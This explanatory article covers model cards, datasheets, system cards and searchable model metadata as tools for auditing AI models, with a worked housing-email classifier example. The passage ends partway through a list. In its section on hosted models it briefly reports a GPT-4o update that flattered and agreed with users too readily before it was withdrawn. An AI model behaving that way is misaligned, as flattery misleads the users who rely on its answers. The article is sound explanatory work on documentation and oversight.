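# Searchable model metadata and model cards in the auditing of AI systems

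## What model cards and model metadata are, and what they are meant to achieve

A model card is a document for human readers that describes one trained AI model, including its developer, intended uses, test results and limitations. Model metadata is a set of facts about a model stored in named fields, such as "licence: Apache 2.0", so that software can read and sort them. Developers often publish the two together on the model's download page. Both serve those who have to judge a model they did not build, such as companies choosing a model for a product, auditors, regulators tracing a fault, and people harmed by the model.

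### What a trained model is

Suppose a city housing office receives thousands of emails a month from tenants and hires a small company to build a classifier, a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here "urgent" or "not urgent". The company gathers 40,000 old emails that housing staff had already marked (the training data). Rather than writing rules by hand, it runs a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers (the weights) until the program's answers mostly agree with the staff's. Anyone who has the file of weights and software to run it has the model, but they can't learn from reading the file which emails the company used or what the staff counted as urgent. Other people have to guess these things unless the company writes them down.

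Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of passes over the data (epochs). They can record these choices in a line or two of the model card. For example, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 was trained for two epochs on a mixture of 1 million hours of roughly labelled audio and 4 million hours labelled by an earlier Whisper model, according to its card, *whisper-large-v3*, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

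Evaluation means running the finished model on examples that were not in its training data, since a model can do well on familiar emails by having memorised them. The company in the example took an existing language model, which another organisation had trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on the housing emails. This further training is called fine-tuning, the existing model is the base model, and the chain of base models and datasets behind a model is its lineage. A model can inherit faults from its lineage, so if the base model handles misspelt English badly, the housing classifier may too. A year later the company retrains on newer emails and releases version 2 under the same name. Its weights differ, so the test results for version 1 do not apply to the model that the housing office, the deployer, is now running.

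### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were responding to failures that had come to light only after companies put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and her later research with others showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the documentation, which, where it existed, contained little about performance or suitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages in nine sections.

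| Section | What belongs in it | Entry for the housing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Version 1; text classifier fine-tuned from a public language model |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users; uses out of scope | Ordering the queue for staff who read every email; not for closing cases |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and conditions that may change performance | Tenant's age; first or second language; email or web form |
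| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Share of urgent emails missed |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | 4,000 emails from last year, 800 of them urgent |
| Training data | The same, as far as the developer can disclose it | 40,000 emails marked by staff |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Miss rates by age, by language, and by both |
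| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life or health, mitigations | Emails mention illness and eviction |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests, advice to users | Few older second-language writers in the test set |

The proposal's main demand is in the seventh section, where Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure and so can a breakdown by one factor at a time. Suppose the housing classifier misses 90 of the 800 urgent test emails, or 11%. The miss rate is 10% for tenants writing in their first language and 15% for those writing in a second. It is also 10% for tenants under 65 and 15% for older ones. Neither gap looks alarming, yet the same 90 misses can include 12 of the 20 urgent emails from older tenants writing in a second language, a miss rate of 60%, while the rate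 for every other combination is 10%. With only 20 emails, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which is why the proposal also asks for confidence intervals.

Mitchell and colleagues took the reasoning from law. In a failed 1976 lawsuit, Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers, but missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

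They also filled in two cards, the first for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. The card also shows how the available data limit what a developer can report. The researchers named skin type as a factor that probably mattered, but the public dataset of celebrity photographs had no labels for it. The second card covered Perspective API's model for scoring how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 treated such terms much more evenly, so a card for one version would have misled users of the other.

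Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of a model card depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended using cards alongside third-party audits.

### Datasheets, FactSheets, system cards and metadata

Several other documents share the model card's purpose but describe different things. A datasheet describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from electronics, where manufacturers publish test results and operating limits for every component. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. For the housing emails, one question would be whether the tenants knew that a company would train a model on their messages. Gebru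 and colleagues did not want datasheets to be automated, because they hoped that answering by hand would make dataset creators reflect. This is in tension with searchable metadata, which is easier to keep up to date when software records it. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

IBM's FactSheet describes a finished service, which may contain many models. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another. It may chain together separate models for recognition, translation and synthesis, none of which the customer sees. A service built from safe models can still be unsafe, so a card for each model would not establish whether the service is safe. The FactSheet was modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches for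 its own product. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests.

System cards also describe more than the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises at the boundary of the whole system. Most current system cards come from frontier developers, and they are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two products have identical weights, so a description of the weights alone would be the same for both. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos only to vetted customers, with some of those safeguards relaxed. System cards also change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its account of the alignment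 tests six days later.

Structured metadata differs from all of these in form. For the housing classifier it might look like this:

```
name: housing-triage
version: 1
task: text-classification
base_model: small-english-lm
training_data: housing-mail-2019-2023
licence: apache-2.0
```

With such fields for many models, a program can list every model fine-tuned from small-english-lm without anyone reading every card. In 2022, researchers proposed organising whole collections of models for queries of this kind. Real pages mix fields and prose. At the top of Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, fields give the task as automatic speech recognition and the licence as Apache 2.0. The figure of 680,000 hours of training audio is in the prose below, where a filter on fields will not find it. The card itself can also be made of fields. Google's Model Card Toolkit, which TensorFlow's *Model Card* guide documents,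 stores a card under a schema (an agreed list of fields) and turns it into a web page for people or a data file for programs.

Developers publish information about a single model in several places. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) lists white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and blog posts. For the purposes of oversight, a model record is therefore everything documented about one version of the model in its card, its metadata and the files they link to.

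### Transparency, audit and accountability

A developer who publishes a model card is being transparent, because outsiders can see information that they could not see before. Audit and accountability are separate achievements, although writers on AI often expect them to follow from transparency.

An audit examines a model, system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation. An auditor would verify a claim about the housing classifier by running it on the same 800 urgent emails again and counting the ones it missed, and would evaluate the classifier by testing it on emails the auditor chose.

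Anthropic's system card is an example of transparency without a full audit. It includes unflattering results, such as the new model giving undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers, including the nonprofit METR, examined particular risks, and for the rest a reader has to trust the company's figures. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not remove the need for this trust, because public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened a bad result, and because some of the missing details are rightly confidential. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but their point about test conditions holds regardless.

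Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government that much of the AI literature follows, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a journalist, and the consequences can be fines or a lost career. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but not enough for it, since open information "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that people whom a system has harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum, which in the housing case means the tenants.

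Records give the forum the information it works from. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) says that, to be fit for this use, records should be relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the forum. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require certain developers to keep such records.

The Whisper case shows how far disclosure can fall short of accountability. OpenAI had warned users against relying on the model in high-risk domains. In October 2024, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that Whisper sometimes added passages that nobody had spoken, including a medication that does not exist. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were nevertheless using a transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, and the tool had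 been used for an estimated 7 million medical visits. Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve the notes, but it erased the original recordings, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox reported that OpenAI's spokesperson replied by pointing to the warning in the model card.

The public warning was not binding. Whisper's developers had acknowledged in the model card on Hugging Face that nobody can restrict a model to its intended uses after release. The press did act as an informal forum of the kind Bovens allows, and it obtained an answer. But the disclosure alone did not involve any body that could make OpenAI, Nabla or the hospitals justify the use or stop it. A published warning can even help a developer pass responsibility on. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting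 Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this problem, in which authors may document a known harm to justify work that causes it, and leave the harm unaddressed.

### Five premises

The hope behind searchable model records is that they can help to turn disclosure into accountability. The argument for that hope has five premises:

1. Developers can record the facts that matter for risk as fields.
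2. They fill the fields in.
3. The entries are true, and stay true as the model changes.
4. Software can search the records across many models at once.
5. Someone with access to the records, and with power over the developer or deployer, uses the answers.

Accountability by this route needs all five, though it can also come by other routes, such as a court ordering a company to hand over its files or an employee talking to a newspaper. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, likewise treats accountability itself as a relation that holds only if an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation and consequences are all present.

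Suppose researchers find that small-english-lm, the base model of the housing classifier, tends to overlook the word "no" in short messages, so the classifier may treat "no heating, baby ill" as routine. A regulator wants to know which public offices run models descended from it, and which of those models put tenants or patients at risk. If the first premise fails, the regulator can search for the descendants but can't tell which are dangerous, because the danger depends on something no field records, such as whether staff still read the emails at the bottom of the queue.

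If the company has left the base model field empty, the classifier never appears in the results, and the regulator can't tell that it is missing. The entry may also be out of date. If the company switched to small-english-lm in version 2 but left the old entry in place, the search misses a model that it should have found. These two losses compound. Suppose 1,000 models descend from the faulty one, 70% of their records have the field filled in, and 90% of those entries are correct. The search then finds 630, and the regulator can't tell from the results which of the models left out are the other 370 and which have no connection to the fault.

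Without the fourth premise, every fact may be recorded correctly, but the facts are scattered through the prose of many thousands of separate cards, which the regulator cannot read before the next cold week. The fifth premise has two parts, access and power. A university researcher might run the search on public records and find the housing office on the list, but be unable to make anyone answer. A regulator might have that power but no right to see the records of models that companies keep private. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices often have access without this power. They can investigate and expose, but usually have to leave enforcement to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

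## Which facts about a model should be recorded

Some facts that matter for risk are easier for developers to record as fields than others. They can enter a licence name or a chip's model number directly, but "no gender bias" is a judgement that depends on the test, the groups compared and the gap a reader will accept. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (Li, Hai and colleagues, 2022) lists questions that people might put to a large collection of models and works back to the fields needed to answer them. One is a search for a person detector with no gender bias. A yes-or-no field would not help much with that search. The record has to hold the error rate for each gender on a named test, so that readers can decide what gap is too large.

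We can work back from questions about risk in the same way to get six groups of fields. The entries in this table are for the housing classifier.

| Group | What a reader needs to find out | Useless entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the faulty model, or a descendant of it? | "Our latest triage model" | Version 2; hash of the weight file; fine-tuned from small-english-lm 1.3; Apache 2.0 |
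| Datasets | Whose data went in, and who is missing? | "Customer emails" | 40,000 emails to one office, 2019–2023, marked by its staff; duplicates removed |
| Hyperparameters | Could someone repeat the training? | "Standard settings" | Three epochs; learning rate 0.00002; random seed 17 |
| Evaluation | How often does it fail, on whom, under what conditions? | "Accuracy: 94%" | 90 of 800 urgent emails missed at a threshold of 0.5, with rates by age and language |
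| Hardware | What did training consume, and what can run the model? | "Trained on GPUs" | One H100 chip for 20 minutes; runs in 2 GB of memory |
| Intended use and limits | Did the developer test it for this job? | "For research purposes" | Ordering a queue that staff read in full; untested on emails under five words |

### Identity

A regulator tracing a fault in small-english-lm has to find out which other models were built from it, and model names are an unreliable way to do this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of more than 200,000 test results. Its list of the most-tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604, which software that matches names exactly treats as two models. Combined, they would rank second in the list, three runs ahead of GPT-4.

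A hash of the weight file avoids this problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters in the common SHA-256 version), and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If the hash of the file on the housing office's server matches the hash in the record, the office has the model that the record describes. A mismatch doesn't prove that the office has a substantially different model, because saving the same weights in another format or rounding them to save memory also changes the hash, though the model may behave almost as before.

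A hash shows only whether two files are identical, so the entry also needs lineage fields to show whether two models are related. "Based on an open language model" is too vague for this purpose. The entry should give the base model's exact version, ideally with its hash, and say how the developer modified it. Compressing a model may reduce its accuracy somewhat, while fine-tuning can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests, so an auditor would test compressed and fine-tuned models differently.

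The licence determines who may use the model and for what. Developers should name the specific licence rather than just call the model "open", because some licences for downloadable models forbid commercial use. They should also record the base model's licence, since its terms may apply to every model derived from it. A company that labels its classifier Apache 2.0 cannot grant rights that the owner of the underlying base model has kept.

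### Training data and settings

Suppose the developer of small-english-lm describes its training data as "web data". A more useful entry would be "English Wikipedia as of 1 March 2023, and pages from .uk sites collected in 2021 and 2022, minus duplicates and pages under 100 words". A reader can tell from this entry that the training data contains little about the housing law of 2024. Removing the short pages might also have made the model weak on short messages.

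The dates and sources of training data also help an auditor judge test results. Once a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is public, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, which are then tested on questions they were trained on. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping part of each test set private for this reason. For the public part, an auditor who knows when and where the developer collected the training data can at least check whether the questions had already been published there.

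The record should also describe the people behind a dataset. The dataset template that McMillan-Major and colleagues developed for Hugging Face has entries for why the curators chose the material, who wrote it, who annotated it and whether it contains personal information. If the housing staff marked broken heating as urgent only in winter, the classifier will have learned their habit, and an entry on how they did the marking would reveal it. Each section of the template came prefilled with "More Information Needed" to encourage people to complete it, but a program that only looks for text would count that placeholder as an entry.

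Li and colleagues want records to list individual data items, since it can matter exactly which ones a model was trained on. The housing company cannot publish tenants' emails, but it can keep the full list privately and publish the counts, dates and filters. Without the private list, it could not tell a tenant whether her email was used to train the model.

Hyperparameters matter less for most questions about risk. They are mainly useful for repeating the training or working out why version 2 behaves differently from version 1. An entry of "standard settings" is not enough for either purpose, because software defaults change. The number of epochs does affect privacy, because a model trained on the same email many times is more likely to memorise it.

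A setting outside training can matter more than any of these. The housing classifier gives each email a score between 0 and 1, and the company treats scores above 0.5 as urgent. Lowering that threshold to 0.3 would catch more urgent emails and raise more false alarms, without changing the model's weights. The threshold should be recorded with the test results, because a deployer who changes it can no longer rely on the published miss rate.

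### Why a bare test score cannot be compared

Meta's language model LLaMA 65B has two reported scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, the software that gives the model the questions and marks its answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that gaps of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests are not uncommon. One harness may take the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability, while another lets the model write freely and looks for an exact match. A model that passes under the first may fail under the second because it writes "The answer is B" instead of "B".

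Two results with the same benchmark name may cover different questions. Batzner and colleagues reran a benchmark from the harness HELM using the official recipe, but got different examples from the official run because the data-processing software now ordered the rows differently. A record should include the benchmark's version, a way to identify the questions, and the prompt. In an "8-shot" test, for instance, the prompt includes eight worked examples before each question, which usually makes the task easier than giving no examples.

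Many current tests evaluate agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, also affects the result. Batzner and colleagues report that on CORE-Bench Hard, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. The ranking of the two versions therefore depends partly on which scaffold the tester chooses.

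The record should also include the test's token budget, which limits how many tokens (words and parts of words) the model can read and write. Without it, readers can't tell whether a low score means only that the tester stopped early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate agents, especially newer ones, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) adds that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

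Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Scores therefore vary between runs, and the number of attempts changes what a score means. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on any one attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. A buyer who will run the model once per task needs the 30% figure.

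The number of questions limits the precision of a test score even when the model always gives the same answers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%. By the same method, a second model that gets 87 right has a range of about 79% to 92%, so its four-point lead is weak evidence that it is better.

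Two results can share the name of a measure but be calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, a tester adds up the model's prediction loss over the text, divides by the text's length, and raises *e* to that power. The length can be in tokens or in words. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on one text, calculated from the same predictions. Someone who compressed the model, measured 8.79 per word and compared it with the published 5.47 could wrongly conclude that compression had made the model much worse.

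None of these details shows which groups the model's errors affect, so even a perfectly documented test needs the subgroup results that Mitchell and colleagues asked for.

Frontier developers' documents are long but have the same weaknesses. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards with supporting material, about 476,000 words in all. It found that even when developers report the same benchmark, differences in reasoning effort, task subsets or scaffolds can make the scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* also attributes the difficulty to choices at every stage of testing.

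### A shared format for evaluation results

Every Eval Ever, the project behind the database, is also a format for recording these conditions. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. In September, Ghosh (2026), in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, presented the coalition's work with AISI. AISI's own harness, Inspect, is one of three whose results the coalition's software can convert automatically. A simplified record for the housing classifier might look like this:

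```
source_metadata:
  source_type: evaluation_run
  evaluator_relationship: first_party
model_info:
  id: triage-company/housing-triage-v1
eval_library:
  name: in-house test script
  version: 0.4
evaluation_results:
  evaluation_name: urgent emails missed
  source_data: 4,000 private emails, 800 urgent
  metric_config:
    lower_is_better: true
  score_details:
    score: 0.1125
detailed_evaluation_results: one line per email, in a separate file
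```

The first block identifies the tester. "First party" means that the developer tested its own model, so a reader may want to give the results less weight. The second block identifies the model and, where relevant, the service or software that ran it. This example has no block for settings such as temperature because the classifier does not generate text. If a tester does not know a setting, the format shows it as missing rather than assuming a default. The results block includes whether higher or lower scores are better, since 0.31 is a good score on a measure of toxicity but a poor one on a coding test.

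The last line points to an optional file of individual inputs, outputs and scores, which may be the most useful part for an auditor. The format has no dedicated top-level field for subgroups, but anyone with the individual results and the tenants' ages could calculate the miss rate for older tenants, even if the company had not.

A result reaches the public in five steps:

1. The tester runs the benchmark, and the harness saves a log. A contributor can also start from a score in a paper or on a leaderboard.
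2. A converter copies the details from the log into the shared format.
3. A validator checks that the required fields are present and have the right type, and warns of likely duplicates.
4. The record enters the database under its own identifier. Nobody may edit it afterwards, so contributors correct errors by adding a new record that replaces the old one.
5. A second converter can write a short entry for the model's page on Hugging Face, with the benchmark, the task, the score and a link back to the full record.

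The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes the last step, posting scores to the model's Hugging Face page. The converter flags any conflicts with scores already on the page, and a person must approve each batch before it is posted. The page then labels each score as coming from the model's author, the community or an independent check. The model's author can still hide results on the page, so an auditor should also search the database.

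The database keeps conflicting results, including both LLaMA scores, and its maintainers do not decide which of two valid tests is right. This is more useful to an auditor than a single number, because the disagreement is a reason to investigate. Only a few fields are compulsory and the settings block is optional, so a record can pass validation without a temperature or a prompt. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements loose because stricter ones would have excluded many existing results. As a result, the service that ran the model is unknown or unreported for more than 98% of runs.

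The validator can check an entry's form but not whether it is true. Conversion can also add errors. When one harness's log has no numeric score for a question, the converter writes a score of zero and marks the answer wrong. An auditor who recalculates results from the individual answers would first have to find these cases.

### Hardware and energy

Readers can use the hardware fields to estimate how much computing and electricity a model's training used. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computing as one sign that a general-purpose model may need stricter oversight.

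This example uses a language model with seven billion parameters (weights), trained on two trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the weights. The example assumes Nvidia H100 chips, which can do at most 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, running at 40% of that peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

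| Step | Calculation | Missing field that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² | Number of parameters, or of training tokens |
| Real speed of one chip | 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 396 trillion a second | Chip model, number format, or share of peak speed achieved |
| Chip-hours | 8.4 × 10²² ÷ 396 trillion ÷ 3,600 = about 59,000 | None, if the two results above are known |
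| Electricity | 59,000 hours × 0.7 kW = about 41,000 kWh | Power drawn by each chip |
| Electricity with cooling | 41,000 kWh × the data centre's overhead | Data centre, or its overhead factor |

If the record said only "trained on GPUs", the calculation could not get past the second step, because the result depends on the type of chip. On A100 chips, the previous generation, the same job at 40% of peak speed would take about 187,000 chip-hours and 75,000 kWh, nearly twice the electricity it would use on H100s. The share of peak speed is the field developers are least likely to think of recording, but it matters almost as much as the chip type. If the H100s ran at 30% of peak instead of 40%, the job would take 79,000 chip-hours, up from 59,000.

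If a developer records the chip-hours directly, readers can skip most of this work and use the formula to check the record. For example, if a developer reported only 10,000 H100 hours for this model, the chips would have had to run at more than twice their maximum 16-bit speed, so at least one entry must be wrong.

Energy records for fine-tuned models should also include their lineage. Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter model once on 40,000 emails of 200 tokens each would take one H100 about 14 minutes and use less than a fifth of a kilowatt-hour. A record with only that figure would be accurate, but it would leave out the base model's training, which used nearly all the electricity behind the model. If every descendant's total included that training, adding the totals together would count it many times.

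Li and colleagues also list a search for models that can run on small devices such as phones. This search requires records of each model's memory use and speed on named hardware. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at four bits, and "runs on consumer hardware" could describe either version. Rounding the weights can change the model's answers, so a buyer also needs to know which version the developer tested.

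### Intended use and limits

A deployer needs to know whether the developer designed and tested the model for the job in question. Phrases such as "for research purposes" and "may make mistakes" do not help. The housing classifier's card is more useful because it names a task, the users and a use that the company rules out. For each stated limit, the developer should cite a test or say that there was none. The office can act on "misses 12 of 20 urgent emails from older second-language writers" but not on "performance may vary between groups".

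The record should also include the conditions of each safety test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada distinguishes tests that imitate an ordinary user from tests in which someone makes the same forbidden request in hundreds of ways. A model can do well on the first kind and badly on the second, and an entry such as "passed safety testing" doesn't show which kind it passed.

Developers cannot know some facts about how a model is used. The company can write that staff should read every email, but only the housing office knows whether they still do in February, with a backlog of 3,000. The deployer should record that fact alongside the model version, the threshold and the person responsible. Part of it can go in a searchable field, such as "human review: all, some or none", with the details in prose beside it. The first premise therefore depends on deployers as well as developers.

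### Hard cases of identity

The identity fields work well for a single file with a single base model, but many models do not fit that description.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so customers never see the weight file and have no hash to check. The provider can also change the model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered and agreed with users too readily, and withdrew it within days, but the name stayed the same throughout. The Every Eval Ever database has 4,443 runs under the plain name GPT-4o, which isn't enough to identify the version that produced each result.

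Dated identifiers such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 help show which version of a model was used, and the coalition's converter for Inspect uses them where the logs contain them. The deployer should save the identifier and the time of each call. Rerunning a fixed set of questions every week would show a large change in behaviour, but not its cause. Only the provider can record the cause, and a record of the weights alone is not enough. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a hash of the weights would not distinguish them. The provider's version number has to change whenever the weights, the safeguards or the built-in instructions change.

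A developer can merge several models of the same design by averaging their weights, for example 60% of one and 40% of another, without any further training. If the base model field has room for only one name, the record omits the other parents. If one of those descends from small-english-lm, the regulator's search misses the merged model even though the developer filled in the field. The record should list every parent with its exact version and share, and name the merging method. Since the parents may be merges themselves, the search has to trace the ancestors of every parent.

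A merged model has learned from all of its parents' datasets, and any of their licences may restrict it. Its parents' test results do not carry over, so it needs its own tests. Averaging the weights of two safe models can produce one that behaves unlike either.

In the last case the weights stay the same and the outputs change. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, and to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Different serving software (the programs that run a model for its users) may add the numbers in a different order. The effect is usually tiny, but when two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Some providers also round the weights to save money.

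Batzner and colleagues saw larger differences when they reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared individual scores with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official outputs of the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, but on the researchers' own machines it produced text and got low but nonzero scores. They attribute this to how the official run served the model. They add that their format can reveal such a discrepancy, but not always its cause if the serving details are missing. The record of any important result should therefore include the serving software and its version, the number format and the chip, as well as the hash.

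### A short list or a full one

Developers could record hundreds of facts about every model, but few would do so voluntarily. *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields for high-impact models, on the grounds that many standards already exist and developers might ignore another comprehensive one. Its scheme has 23 items according to the paper's text, but 36 in the paper's table.

The Atlas scheme gives each item a share of 100 points. Safety evaluation gets 25 and severe risks such as cyberattacks get 20, while the model's version gets two, its version history one and its dependencies one. A developer could leave out all three and still score 96. The weights are reasonable for judging how open a company is about safety, but they suit accountability less well, because a safety result is of little use if nobody can tell which model it belongs to. A record should have to identify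 its model to be accepted, rather than earn a few points for doing so.

The case for a full list is that nobody knows in advance which fact will matter. A filter that removed short web pages would have seemed trivial before researchers found the fault with the word "no". Training software can save such details automatically at almost no cost, but a company that tries to reconstruct them three years later may find that the staff have left and the files are gone. However, requiring developers to write a full list by hand and publish it would burden small teams most, and some of its contents are dangerous or private. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises against publishing jailbreak methods (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage developers to game them.

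Much of this disagreement goes away if the duty to keep a fact is separate from the duty to publish it. A short public list can cover the model's identity, all its parent models, the named data sources, test results with their conditions, the intended uses and the known limits. Developers can keep the rest, including full settings and lists of training items, in files linked to the same hash and open to auditors who have a reason to see them. The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models also assigns different information to different readers.

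Even the short list should let developers explain why a field is empty. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may be unable to find out what data the base model was trained on, and if the field is mandatory, the company will enter something vague like "web data". "Unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld, available to auditors" should therefore all be valid entries. A regulator can then ask the base model's developer about unknown entries, skip those that don't apply, and request the withheld information.

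## How model records are made searchable

Once developers have recorded the right facts about their models, other people need a way to search those facts across many models. *Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) gives the example of a user looking on Hugging Face for a model that can summarise a legal document in plain language. In September 2024 the site had more than a million models, 1,950 of them tagged "summarization". The user could sort these by downloads or likes, but had to scroll through their model cards to find out which ones could handle legal vocabulary or what texts they were trained on.

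Tools for searching model records work at four levels. Each row of this table needs more structure in the records than the row above it. The questions are about small-english-lm, the faulty base model of the housing classifier.

| Level | What the software does | A question it can answer | A question it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Matches words in names and cards | Which cards mention small-english-lm? | Which of those models are built on it? |
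| Tag filter | Matches fixed labels | Which models are text classifiers under Apache 2.0? | Which of them miss more than 10% of urgent messages? |
| Schema query | Compares the values of named fields and combines conditions | Which models have small-english-lm as their base and miss more than 10%? | Which models descend from it through other models? |
| Graph query | Follows links between records | Which models descend from it at any distance, and what data went into them? | Anything that depends on a missing link |

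Keyword search returns irrelevant models and misses relevant ones. A search for descendants of small-english-lm, for example, matches a card that says "unlike small-english-lm, our model handles negation" but misses a descendant whose developer wrote only "built on a compact English model". Pal and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on how prominent the search words are in the documentation, not on the model itself.

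Tags work well for facts that fit a fixed label. But uploaders can add any tag they like, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, so one developer may write "housing" and another "tenancy", and a filter for one misses the other. Tags are also unsuitable for quantities, because software needs a numeric field to find, for example, models that miss more than 10% of urgent messages.

A schema query can find the direct children of small-english-lm. To find later generations, someone has to repeat the query with each new name until no more appear. A single graph query can find all the descendants.

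### The 2022 proposal for queryable model zoos

A model zoo is a collection of trained models that other people can download and reuse. Li and colleagues examined model zoos in 2022 and found that model cards held a lot of information, but in a question-and-answer form that software handles badly. They also found that several commercial and open-source platforms required developers to report only a model's name and version. They listed seven queries that existing model zoos could not answer. Three of these queries mention COCO, OpenImage and ImageNet, which are public datasets of labelled images.

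| Query | What the records must hold |
|---|---|
| 1. Text classifiers trained on a dataset that at least 50 people crowdsourced | The model's task and training dataset; the dataset's number of contributors |
| 2. A dataset from COCO and OpenImage with all the images containing "dog" | The source and labels of each image |
| 3. Models trained on ImageNet with accuracy above 90% | Training dataset; accuracy on a named test |
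| 4. The best model on COCO for detecting people | Comparable results for one class of object |
| 5. A person detector with no gender bias | Error rates for each gender |
| 6. Text generators that do not produce hate speech | The rate of hate speech on a named set of prompts |
| 7. Image classifiers that suit edge devices, such as phones | Speed and memory use on named hardware |

The number of people who crowdsourced a dataset is a fact about the dataset, and hundreds of models may share that dataset. If every model's record repeated the number, some copies would soon disagree. It is better to store it once, in the dataset's own record, and have each model's record point there. Li and colleagues therefore divided their schema into four linked packages:

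- The configuration package describes the model: its task, inputs and outputs, architecture, hyperparameters and the steps that prepare its data.
- The dataset package describes each dataset's source and version, and can go down to individual items.
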